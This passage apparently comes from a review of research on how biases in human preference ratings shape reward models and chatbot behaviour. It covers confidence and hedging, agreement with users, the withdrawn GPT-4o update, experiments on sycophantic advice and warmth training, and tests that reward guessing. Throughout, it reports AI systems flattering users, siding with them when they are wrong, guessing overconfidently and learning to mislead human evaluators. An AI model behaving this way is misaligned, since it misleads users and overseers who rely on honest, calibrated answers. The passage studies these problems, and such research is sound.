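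The figure of 0.8 can't come from the votes. Research on how patients fare after a warm or a blunt consultation could help estimate it, but somebody would still have to decide how much accuracy a given amount of comfort is worth. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of how far a model should favour such a feature "a normative decision".

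## Studies of the ratings used to train language models

If raters score answers higher for sounding confident, their ratings can mislead a reward model. Some researchers test for this bias by rewording answers and collecting new ratings. Others search existing labels for features that winning answers share. Searching existing labels covers far more votes, but it can't easily separate the effect of one feature from the effects of others that usually appear with it.

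### Errors in assertive answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, knew of no earlier work on how tone affects ratings of AI models. They had five language models write product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides. For some answers, they gave the model a hidden instruction to sound authoritative, sound cautious, use simple words or use complex ones, and for the rest they gave no such instruction.

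One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of 1,500 answers from 1 to 5, a second group marked specific errors in them, and a third rated how assertive and how complex each answer was. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error to estimate the true error rates. The table shows how often the crowdworkers and the researchers found a factual error, excluding answers that refused the request.

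| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest factual errors in assertive answers and the most in cautious ones. The researchers found about twice as many errors in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones, so a developer who relied on the crowdworkers would have chosen the less accurate style. The results were similar for answers that misrepresented the user's request.

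Crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they had little time. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and median pay across the experiments was just over £13 an hour. At that rate, they had less than three minutes to look for seven kinds of error in two answers.

Hosking and colleagues acknowledged that their own ratings were not strictly unbiased. They knew what they expected to find and could not be blinded to an answer's tone, so they may have searched harder for errors in assertive answers. Their sample was also small. The 300 examples were divided among five styles, about 60 each, so the error rates for cautious and assertive answers come from roughly 6 and 14 answers with errors. That is too few to be sure that assertive answers contained more errors, but chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

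Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. This may explain why the authors found fewer errors in them, but not why crowdworkers found more.

Crowdworkers may have formed a general impression of an answer and then marked errors to match it. In an earlier experiment with 900 answers, Hosking's team sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different request. The mismatch made the answer irrelevant but no less accurate, yet crowdworkers reported more factual errors in it. Crowdworkers put off by a hesitant answer might likewise report errors that aren't there.

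Among the errors in the 900 answers, refusals lowered overall quality scores the most, while factual errors lowered them much less. Training a model only on such scores would therefore discourage refusals more than factual errors.

#### Does an assertive tone raise the quality score?

Quality scores correlated strongly with ratings of assertiveness (0.68) and moderately with ratings of complexity (0.53). If raters generally preferred simple answers, the correlation with complexity would be negative.

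Neither correlation establishes a cause. A model may write more assertively on subjects where its answers are more accurate, so raters could be rewarding accuracy. The wording of the question may also have inflated the correlation with assertiveness, because crowdworkers rated how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and good answers tend to be persuasive.

The hidden instructions are better evidence because the researchers chose each answer's style. Answers written under the instructions to be assertive and to be complex got slightly higher quality scores, and those written under the instruction to be cautious got the lowest.

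The cautious instruction changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. It told the model to write "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", and refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make regular gin instead. A rater would be right to give that answer a lower score. The instruction also called for self-doubt rather than stated odds, so the experiment didn't test how raters respond to odds.

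### Hedges in existing labels

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined four datasets that had been used to train a public reward model. They counted how many of the chosen and rejected texts contained hedges or emphatic wording such as "I'm 100% certain".

| Wording | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Emphatic | 2.72% | 2.95% |

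Hedged and emphatic wording were both slightly more common in rejected texts. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the raters were biased against uncertainty but not in favour of certainty.

That distinction may be less clear than it seems, because plain statements can also seem certain. In another of their experiments, 25 people saw questions about obscure capital cities with only the opening words of an AI's reply, and decided whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. They relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time when it began with a plain statement, about as often as when it was emphatic. When it hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. Raters who prefer plain texts to hedged ones could therefore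 still be rewarding apparent certainty.

The bias in the labels was small. If "9% less often" means that plain texts won 54.5% of the comparisons and hedged texts won 45.5%, the penalty for hedging is about 0.2 on the scale used earlier for the headache answers. That is well below the bonus of 0.7 for Price and Stone's overconfident adviser.

Some of the penalty may also be deserved. Writers hedge more when they know less, so the hedged texts may have been worse in other ways. A search for phrases can't distinguish a justified hedge from a needless one. One of the four datasets appears from its name to be synthetic, so some of the labels may not have come from people.

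#### Votes on a public website

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) studied 10,000 conversations, with votes from the summer of 2024, from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote. An AI model judged which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, and the researchers compared its judgments with the votes.

The measure amounts to the share of pairs in which the answer with more of the trait won, minus the share in which it lost. A score of 0.10 means that in 1,000 pairs, the answer with more of the trait won about 100 more times than it lost.

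| Trait | Score |
|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 |
| More verbose | 0.16 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 |
| More confident statements | 0.10 |
| Admits more limitations or uncertainty | −0.05 |
| More concise | −0.09 |

Confidence was almost as closely associated with winning as factual correctness. However, more capable models may be both more accurate and more confident, so voters could have favoured confident answers only because they were more often accurate. Some of the AI judge's correctness ratings may also be wrong.

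These results seem to conflict with Zhou's, since confident answers did better here. But Zhou's team counted emphatic phrases, whereas an AI judge could also call an answer more confident because it used plain statements without hedges. Raters who dislike hedges and also don't like phrases such as "I'm 100% certain" could produce both results.

Findeis and colleagues also compared experts with non-experts who had labelled the same answers. The groups had similar preferences, but the experts' were weaker. For example, verbosity scored 0.30 to 0.32 among experts and 0.37 among non-experts. Confidence was not among the five traits on which the groups differed most, so hiring experts may do little to change how raters respond to it.

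Nearly all this evidence is in English, and Zhou's team notes that hedging varies considerably between languages and cultures. Researchers could repeat the analysis on the French government's open dataset, which Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe in *compar:IA*. The dataset contains more than 250,000 votes, and about 89% of its data is in French.

### When reward models go further than raters

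Zhou's team also tested the reward model trained on the four datasets. They gave it questions about capital cities with plain, emphatic or hedged replies. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

Under the standard formula, a gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies means that raters should choose the plain one more than 99% of the time. In the training data, raters chose plain texts only slightly more often than hedged ones. The comparison is rough because the test replies were so short that the hedge made up much of the text, and raters may object more to a hedge when the question has a definite answer. Even so, the reward model seems to have greatly exaggerated the slight preference for plain texts in the labels.

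Newer reward models still penalize hedges. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one Zhou's team had used and the one that then led a major public ranking. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers to questions on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. All five models tended to score wrong answers lower with this hedge than without it. The hedge should not lower a wrong answer's score, because it at least warns the user. When the researchers hedged the correct answer, the models' accuracy in choosing between correct and wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6%.

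This confirms that the problem has persisted since the models of 2023, but only for hedges that express self-doubt. Gaertig and Simmons's participants had liked advice that included odds, and this hedge included none.

Not all biases in reward models come from raters. Fein and colleagues found that the oldest of the five reward models they tested gave long-winded answers higher scores, while several newer ones gave them lower scores. The developers of the newer models had selected training data to remove a preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

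#### People and reward models on the same answers

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared people and reward models more directly, on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to produce pairs that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Most were online workers, but the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions were technical.

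On average, the features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with a reward model's (+0.36). People chose the longer version 33.7% of the time, and the reward models chose it 60.1% of the time. For the version with more jargon, the rates were 20.9% and 47.5%. People clearly disliked jargon, but it had little overall effect on the reward models' choices.

The reward models and people agreed more closely on lists than they did on average. The models chose answers formatted as lists almost 90% of the time, and people preferred them about as often.

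The training labels may explain why a model trained on ratings doesn't penalize jargon, even if raters dislike it. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the reward models. When only one answer contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time, compared with 65.5% for a list when the other answer wasn't one.

In ordinary answers, jargon may accompany real merits, such as detail or accuracy. Suppose a rater compares a precise answer full of technical terms with a simple but mistaken one, and correctly picks the precise one. A reward model that can't judge the facts may learn from such choices to reward the technical terms, even if every choice was correct.

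These results weaken the case that raters are to blame, but don't rule it out. The online workers had to justify each choice in writing, which may have made them more careful than ordinary annotators. Bharadwaj's team calls the training labels human, but they come from several combined datasets, and some may have been generated by AI. The experiment also didn't test confidence, so it's unclear whether people would object to a hedge if nothing else about the answer changed.

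Reward models may have many opportunities to learn such shortcuts. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) examined seven datasets and found that a small number of human-interpretable features account for most of the preference signal. These features may be good or bad reasons for a choice, but a reward model can learn them without learning why raters chose as they did.

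### Agreement with the user's views

Sycophancy is the best-known problem that researchers have attributed to raters. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference labels and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for this result. A rater may find an agreeing answer kinder or more supportive even if she doesn't share the user's belief, or she may share the belief and think the answer is right.

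Developers could ask raters to judge accuracy separately, which may help when raters favor an answer out of kindness but won't help when they share the user's misconception.

Raters seem to prefer emotional support in answers to requests for personal advice. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 such requests from three datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. Raters may therefore have wanted a gentler tone without wanting the model to take the user's side.

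#### When agreement is warranted

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) considered whether the user's claim was valid as well as whether the answer agreed with it, because agreeing with a correct user is not sycophancy. It studied three datasets. HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, contains choices by crowdworkers who imagined they had written the requests. Chatbot Arena contains votes by real users. Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries, and its creators designed it to study differences in values.

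An AI grader placed each answer on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it. The table compares the preferred answer with the alternative.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

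When one answer was more agreeable than the other, raters preferred it about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. This preference was modest and partly justified. The next table shows the gap for three kinds of claim.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
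| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters in all three datasets preferred agreement when the user had the facts right. The most worrying result is the preference for agreement among Chatbot Arena users whose claims about morals or relationships were invalid (+23.4). On such claims, HH-RLHF's crowdworkers showed only a small gap between more and less agreeable answers, and Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

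Raters weren't reliably more careful when the stakes were high. In HH-RLHF, the gap fell from 12.5 points when little depended on the claim to 2.9 when a lot did, but in Chatbot Arena it rose from 7.8 to 16.3.

The results for invalid claims fit the conjecture by Shapira's team about people who rate answers to their own questions, as Chatbot Arena users do. But the datasets also differ in their raters, topics and models. A better test would have users and outsiders rate the same answers.

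In the pairs with Bharadwaj's rewritten answers, the user's message expressed an opinion and the rewritten answer validated it. Outside raters chose the rewritten answer only about half the time. Agreement may therefore have little appeal for people who don't hold the opinion themselves, although the model was also instructed not to overdo the validation.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their data weaken the simple explanation that models flatter users because raters generally like agreement. But they point out that a model trained on a dataset full of valid claims could still learn to associate agreement with reward. As with jargon, raters could be right to prefer the agreeing answers, and the model could still learn to agree too often.

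These results depend on the AI grader, which judges both the claim and the answer. It matched the human verdict on about 92% of 299 test cases, and two other AI graders found gaps in the same direction. That is fairly reassuring, but the grader's errors could still affect the results if they are more common for some kinds of claim, especially when the gap is only a few points.

### Mostly correct answers and irrelevant citations

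Raters can also miss errors when neither tone nor agreement is involved. By the usual standard, a summary is faithful only if its source supports every sentence. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether human labels follow this rule by having five AI models rate each sentence of the summaries in four widely used test sets. The human labels matched the average of the sentence ratings better than they matched the strict rule. A manual check confirmed that many summaries labelled faithful contained factual errors.

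Raters seem to have accepted summaries that were mostly right. That may be sensible for a film review, but medical advice with nine correct sentences and one wrong dose is dangerous, and a label that reflects its average quality won't show the error. The crowdworkers in Hosking's experiment may have done something similar when they let their general impressions affect their search for errors.

Citations may impress people who don't open them. *Search Arena* (2025) examined votes on answers from models that search the web. Users preferred answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations were almost as strongly associated with winning as citations that supported the claim (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

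Raters in two other studies were more discerning about citations. Users of *SciArena* (2025), a site for questions about scientific literature, clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly matched to the claims. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people preferred fewer but more varied citations and penalized answers whose citations didn't match the reference list.

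However, raters can see a mismatched reference list on the page, while they have to read a source to discover that it doesn't support the claim. People who ask about scientific papers may also know the literature or care more about sources. These results are therefore compatible with the finding that users of a general search tool rewarded irrelevant citations, and they suggest that the problem depends on who is rating and how much effort a check takes.

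### Raters who contradict themselves

All these studies treat a label as a real judgment, even if a mistaken one, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that some labels may not reflect any stable judgment. In one dataset, the same person rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another, where people rated the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. When the same person rated two requests with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

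The least consistent raters were also more lenient, so removing them changed the average more than it would have if their inconsistency were only random error. The more consistent half rated requests about 13 points more harmful, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests.

This shows that the choice of raters can change the result. It doesn't show which result is right, because there was no independent measure of harm and raters can be consistently too strict. The scale may explain part of the link between high ratings and consistency, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The raters judged requests rather than comparing answers, so the 18.6% can't be applied directly to preference labels. Ghafouri's team leaves open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better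 reward model.

In one study, demographic, ideological and psychological traits did little or nothing to predict which raters would be inconsistent, so a company would find it hard to screen out such raters before they start work.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking at raters' working conditions. Annotators may switch between ranking answers and labelling violent or disturbing material, and the distress could affect which answers they prefer. They suggest that a model trained on these ratings might offer unusually quick and intense emotional validation.

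The idea that disturbing work makes raters favor warm, validating answers remains a hypothesis. The public evidence of strain comes mostly from people who moderate content or label it for safety, with much less from people who rank answers. Public datasets also rarely record what a rater saw earlier, how long they had been working or when they took breaks. To test the idea directly, a company could ask the same people to compare similar pairs of answers before and after disturbing work, while another group does neutral work between comparisons. A model's warm, validating style is not by itself evidence that its raters were distressed, since calm raters may like warmth too.

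## Effects seen in trained and deployed models

OpenAI has described one case in which training on biased user ratings apparently changed how a model behaved. At the time, 500 million people were using the product each week.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and the update reached all users on Friday. By Sunday, the company had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

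The updated model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI published two explanations for GPT‑4o's sycophancy. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed it to focusing too much on short-term feedback. The company had wanted to improve the model's default personality and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

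In its second explanation, on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that it had combined several changes in training, meant to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of users and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

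Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flattering answer scores one point lower than an honest one on the primary signal but two points higher on users' clicks. If clicks make up 20% of the total reward, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall (0.8 × −1 + 0.2 × 2). If they make up 40%, it scores 0.2 points higher (0.6 × −1 + 0.4 × 2). Strong training can nearly eliminate the lower-scoring answer, so a moderate increase in the clicks' share of the reward could turn a mostly honest model into a mostly flattering one.

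#### What the tests showed and what the testers noticed

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the new model seemed to like it.

That second test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers, and how much people used the model. If users favour flattery when they give feedback for training, they will probably favour it during testing too, so a good result is weak evidence that the model has not become sycophantic.

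Some experienced staff who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not explicitly made it part of hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The company's pre-release checks also had no specific test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh a few people's impressions against favourable numbers. It relied on the numbers, and later called this the wrong decision.

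#### How much the case proves

The episode fits the conjecture Shapira's team had made that people who rate answers to their own questions will reward agreement. Chatbot Arena's users showed the same tendency when their claims about morals or relationships were invalid. The episode is also unusual because the effect appeared in a real product.

But OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison of the model with and without the thumbs data. It called its explanation an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. In some cases, the model's memory of a user also made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI also did not say what its primary reward signal consisted of. If that signal included ratings from paid annotators, some human ratings were restraining sycophancy while others encouraged it.

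User feedback also helped OpenAI notice the problem over the first weekend. People may enjoy one flattering answer and still dislike a model that flatters them every time. A click records only the first reaction, which is presumably why OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### What people think of sycophantic advice, and what it does to them

OpenAI's accounts don't show whether the flattering answers harmed anyone. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans that measured both how people rated sycophantic advice and how it affected them.

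In the first two experiments, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged all four posters to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the posters. Participants read a reply that either supported what they had done or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model for eight rounds. The researchers set up one version of the model to take the user's side and another to challenge it.

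The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales after sycophantic advice than after the other kind.

| Measure | Imagined conflict, experiment 1 | Imagined conflict, experiment 2 | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
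| Wish to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

All the differences were statistically significant. People gave better ratings to the advice that left them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after the challenging advice, compared with 50% after the sycophantic advice.

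The effect on ratings was modest. The confidence interval for quality in the third experiment implies that a person rating the sycophantic model would give a higher score than a different person rating the challenging one about 59% of the time. Raters chose the more agreeable answer about as often in two of the preference datasets Bhattacharjee's team studied. The match may be a coincidence, since Cheng's participants each saw only one model, but training could amplify a preference of that size.

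Asking people to rate honesty instead of quality might not have helped. Participants trusted the sycophantic model's integrity more and often described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the second experiment, people who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly affected by its sycophancy.

#### Was it agreement or tone?

Agreement seems to have mattered more than warmth in making people like the sycophantic replies. In the first experiment, half of the replies were written in a warm, informal style and half in a neutral, machine-like one. The style had no significant effect on how participants rated the replies' quality or on how right they felt they were. Making a sycophantic model sound more formal would therefore probably not protect its users.

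In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those told a person wrote it rated the reply higher, but the label made no detectable difference to how much sycophancy changed participants' views of the conflict. This suggests that people can think less of advice because it comes from an AI and still be swayed by it.

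#### Limits of the experiments

In the third experiment, nobody checked who had been at fault in the conflicts participants described. Some participants may have behaved well, and they would have been right to feel surer of themselves and had little to apologise for. The first two experiments have a better standard because users of a Reddit forum had judged the conduct, though not everyone shares that forum's norms.

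The advice also always took a side, so the results can't show whether support raised the ratings or disapproval lowered them. The researchers considered adding a neutral reply but found that people often read neutrality as approval. They measured people's intentions right after the advice, so it is unclear whether any relationships suffered.

#### How common is sycophancy?

Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. On average, the models' responses approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. When the models were given 2,000 posts from the same Reddit forum, all by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong, their responses sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The human rate was zero because the researchers had chosen only posts with that verdict, so the gap is larger than it would be for a typical dispute.

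The models approved of 47% of a set of statements about potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

Cheng and colleagues think that optimising models for immediate satisfaction has probably already made them more sycophantic. Their experiments support part of that argument by showing that users would reward sycophancy. But their comparison of 11 models can't establish the cause, because the researchers did not compare models trained on ratings with similar models trained without them.

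### When a model learns to sound warm

Raters could also make a model less accurate without choosing a false answer. If they reward warmth, and warmth goes together with agreement in the text that models learn from, then training for warmth might also make a model agree with users more.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models, ranging from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o itself, to imitate the rewritten answers.

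The researchers tested the models before and after warmth training on questions with known answers, about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got 4% to 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. The training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on medical questions, the largest increase. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above this average.

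The increase also depended on what the user said alongside the question.

| Message | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question from a user who admires or defers to the model | 5.2 |
| Question from a user who expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with a mistaken belief about the answer | 11.0 |

Users who are sad or mistaken are therefore more likely to get a wrong answer from a warm model, and they may also appreciate warmth the most. In the headache example, the worried woman might be more likely than a curious medical student to hear that the headache is certainly caused by tension.

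#### Is warmth really the cause?

Any extra training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with changes in error rate ranging from a 13-point fall to a 3-point rise. All but the smallest of the warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of broad knowledge and school mathematics, so most of them had not simply become less capable. Warm answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in error rate only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

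GPT-4o could have softened or dropped facts in some of the rewritten answers, in which case the models were partly imitating errors. The researchers compared 50 of the rewritten answers with the originals, but not the rest. Telling three of the models to be warm, without any training, produced similar but smaller and less consistent losses, which suggests that errors in the rewritten answers aren't the whole explanation.

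#### What this implies about raters

The warmth training experiment shows that a model can lose accuracy when it learns a style that raters might like. It doesn't show that raters make models inaccurate, because no one rated any answers during the training. It is also less clear whether raters do like this style. Cheng's participants did not rate warm replies higher, though the *ELEPHANT* study found more emotional validation in the answers that raters had preferred.

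Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two reasons why warmth and error go together. People often soften the truth to be kind, and models may learn this from human writing. Earlier training on ratings may also have taught the models to put warmth before correctness. All five models had already had some training as assistants, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. Repeating it on models trained only on ordinary text would help to do so.

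*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training a model for human approval raised human evaluators' error rates more than it raised the correctness of the model's answers.

### A rival explanation: tests that reward guessing

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that overconfident models may have learned to guess because of automatically graded tests.

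False answers can start in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text before anyone rates its answers. Unlike spelling, birthdays follow no pattern that a model can learn, so it has little chance of getting a birthday right if the date appears only once in the training text, for example in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplified assumptions, a model that predicts text well will give false answers about such facts at a rate at least roughly equal to the share that appear exactly once in its training text, even if that text contains no errors. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

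The second step concerns why later training doesn't remove the problem. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. Developers use such scores to choose data, training methods and models, so they may select for guessing.

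Two of OpenAI's models illustrate the incentive. The table shows how they did on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Result | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |

On the ordinary test, o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini by correct answers, although it made almost four times as many errors. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini had scored lower on the ordinary test because it left more questions unanswered, though it could answer at least as many correctly.

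These results show that common tests reward guessing. The researchers changed the models' scoring and instructions but not their training, so the results don't show that either model guesses because of the tests. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on an earlier version of the work, Vempala called it "entirely theoretical". Kalai and colleagues also treat human ratings as part of the solution, listing RLHF among the methods that reduce false answers.

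#### What would tell the two causes apart

Tests that check only whether an answer is correct mainly explain why models guess, rather than why they sound sure. If a model answers a trivia question with "Probably 1953, but I'd put it at only 40%" and 1953 is correct, such a test should give it full marks, just as it would for "1953". The model therefore has a reason to answer but little reason to hide its doubts. Raters give it a reason to hide them to the extent that they mark down hedges, and reward models have penalised self-doubt much more heavily than raters have.

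If a model guesses but accurately states how uncertain it is, the tests are the more likely cause of the guessing. If it also sounds certain about its guesses, something else has probably contributed, such as raters or the style of the text it imitated. This distinction is imperfect because some tests accept only a single letter or number, and a strict grader might count a hedged answer as no answer.

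A model that guesses instead of saying "I don't know" is less informative. Training on ratings could also encourage such guessing, since crowdworkers in the study by Hosking et al. marked down refusals to answer more than factual errors.

Scoring for accuracy can't explain sycophancy, because most test questions don't include the user's opinion, and a model that agrees with a mistaken opinion loses the point. The sycophancy of the GPT-4o update and the overconfidence of models on trivia questions may therefore have different causes, even if raters contributed to both.

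A training experiment could separate the causes more directly. A developer could train four copies of the same model using automatic checks, and add human ratings for two of them. Within each pair, the checks would give one copy credit for "I don't know" and the other none. If the copies trained on ratings became more overconfident than the others under both scoring rules, the ratings would be responsible for that difference. If overconfidence depended on the scoring rule, with or without ratings, the scoring rule would be responsible. The experiment would also show how much each contributed if both did. The developer would also have to test the original model, which might already have learned a confident tone from its training text.

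### How current models express confidence

Kalai and colleagues also tested four leading models in February 2026: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They told the models how much credit they would get for declining to answer a SimpleQA question. If declining earns 75% credit, for example, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. At both 75% and 90% credit, all four models scored worse than they would have by declining every question. They declined more often as the credit rose, so they took some account of the instructions, but they still answered too many questions that they got wrong.

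When the credit was 50%, all four models did better than one that always declined. Their self-assessment was therefore useful for identifying answers that were more likely right than wrong, but not answers that were almost certainly right. This measures when models answer, not how certain their answers sound.

#### Wording and internal confidence

Another line of research compares a model's wording with signs of its internal confidence, such as how often it repeats a claim when asked the same question again. If it gives a different date each time but always writes "It was definitely", its wording doesn't match its confidence. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models this way and found that their wording largely failed to match their confidence.

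In June 2026, Gani, Meskin and colleagues extended this to reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer (*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*). An AI judge scored how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1. The researchers compared these scores with three estimates of the model's internal confidence, including how strongly it favoured particular words and whether it would write a consistent step if it tried again.

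The models sounded fairly decisive even on questions they rarely got right. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 62.8% of a set of competition mathematics problems, and the steps in its solutions had an average decisiveness of 0.83. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-level questions, it got 6.3% right, and its average decisiveness was 0.68. These numbers don't measure calibration directly, because a failed solution can contain many correct steps where a confident tone is justified.

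The researchers also compared two ordinary models with versions that other developers had trained to reason by imitating solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the scores before and after that training. Internal confidence is estimated from the model's internal activity and word probabilities.

| Model and test | Decisiveness: before, after | Internal confidence: before, after |
|---|---|---|
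| Llama 3.1, competition mathematics | 0.79, 0.63 | 0.88, 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1, graduate-level questions | 0.80, 0.46 | 0.84, 0.89 |
| Qwen 2.5, competition mathematics | 0.97, 0.75 | 0.94, 0.93 |
| Qwen 2.5, graduate-level questions | 0.96, 0.58 | 0.91, 0.93 |

The models' answers began to include hesitation, self-questioning and corrections, but the models' internal confidence hardly changed. They seem to have copied only a cautious style. A user who took the hesitation as a sign of low confidence would be misled, just as one who trusted a confident tone could be.

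This training step used no human ratings, yet it made the models' tone considerably less confident. Ratings that penalize hedging would have the opposite effect. Imitation doesn't always make a model sound more hesitant, though. The researchers found that a version of another small model, Qwen3, that had learned from a newer DeepSeek-R1 sounded more decisive than the original Qwen3 but had lower internal confidence.

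Conclusions about internal confidence depend on how researchers measure it. Across whole solutions, the correlation between decisiveness and internal confidence was 0.63 with one estimate of internal confidence and 0.10 with another. Models may not have a single internal level of confidence that their wording could reflect accurately or inaccurately.

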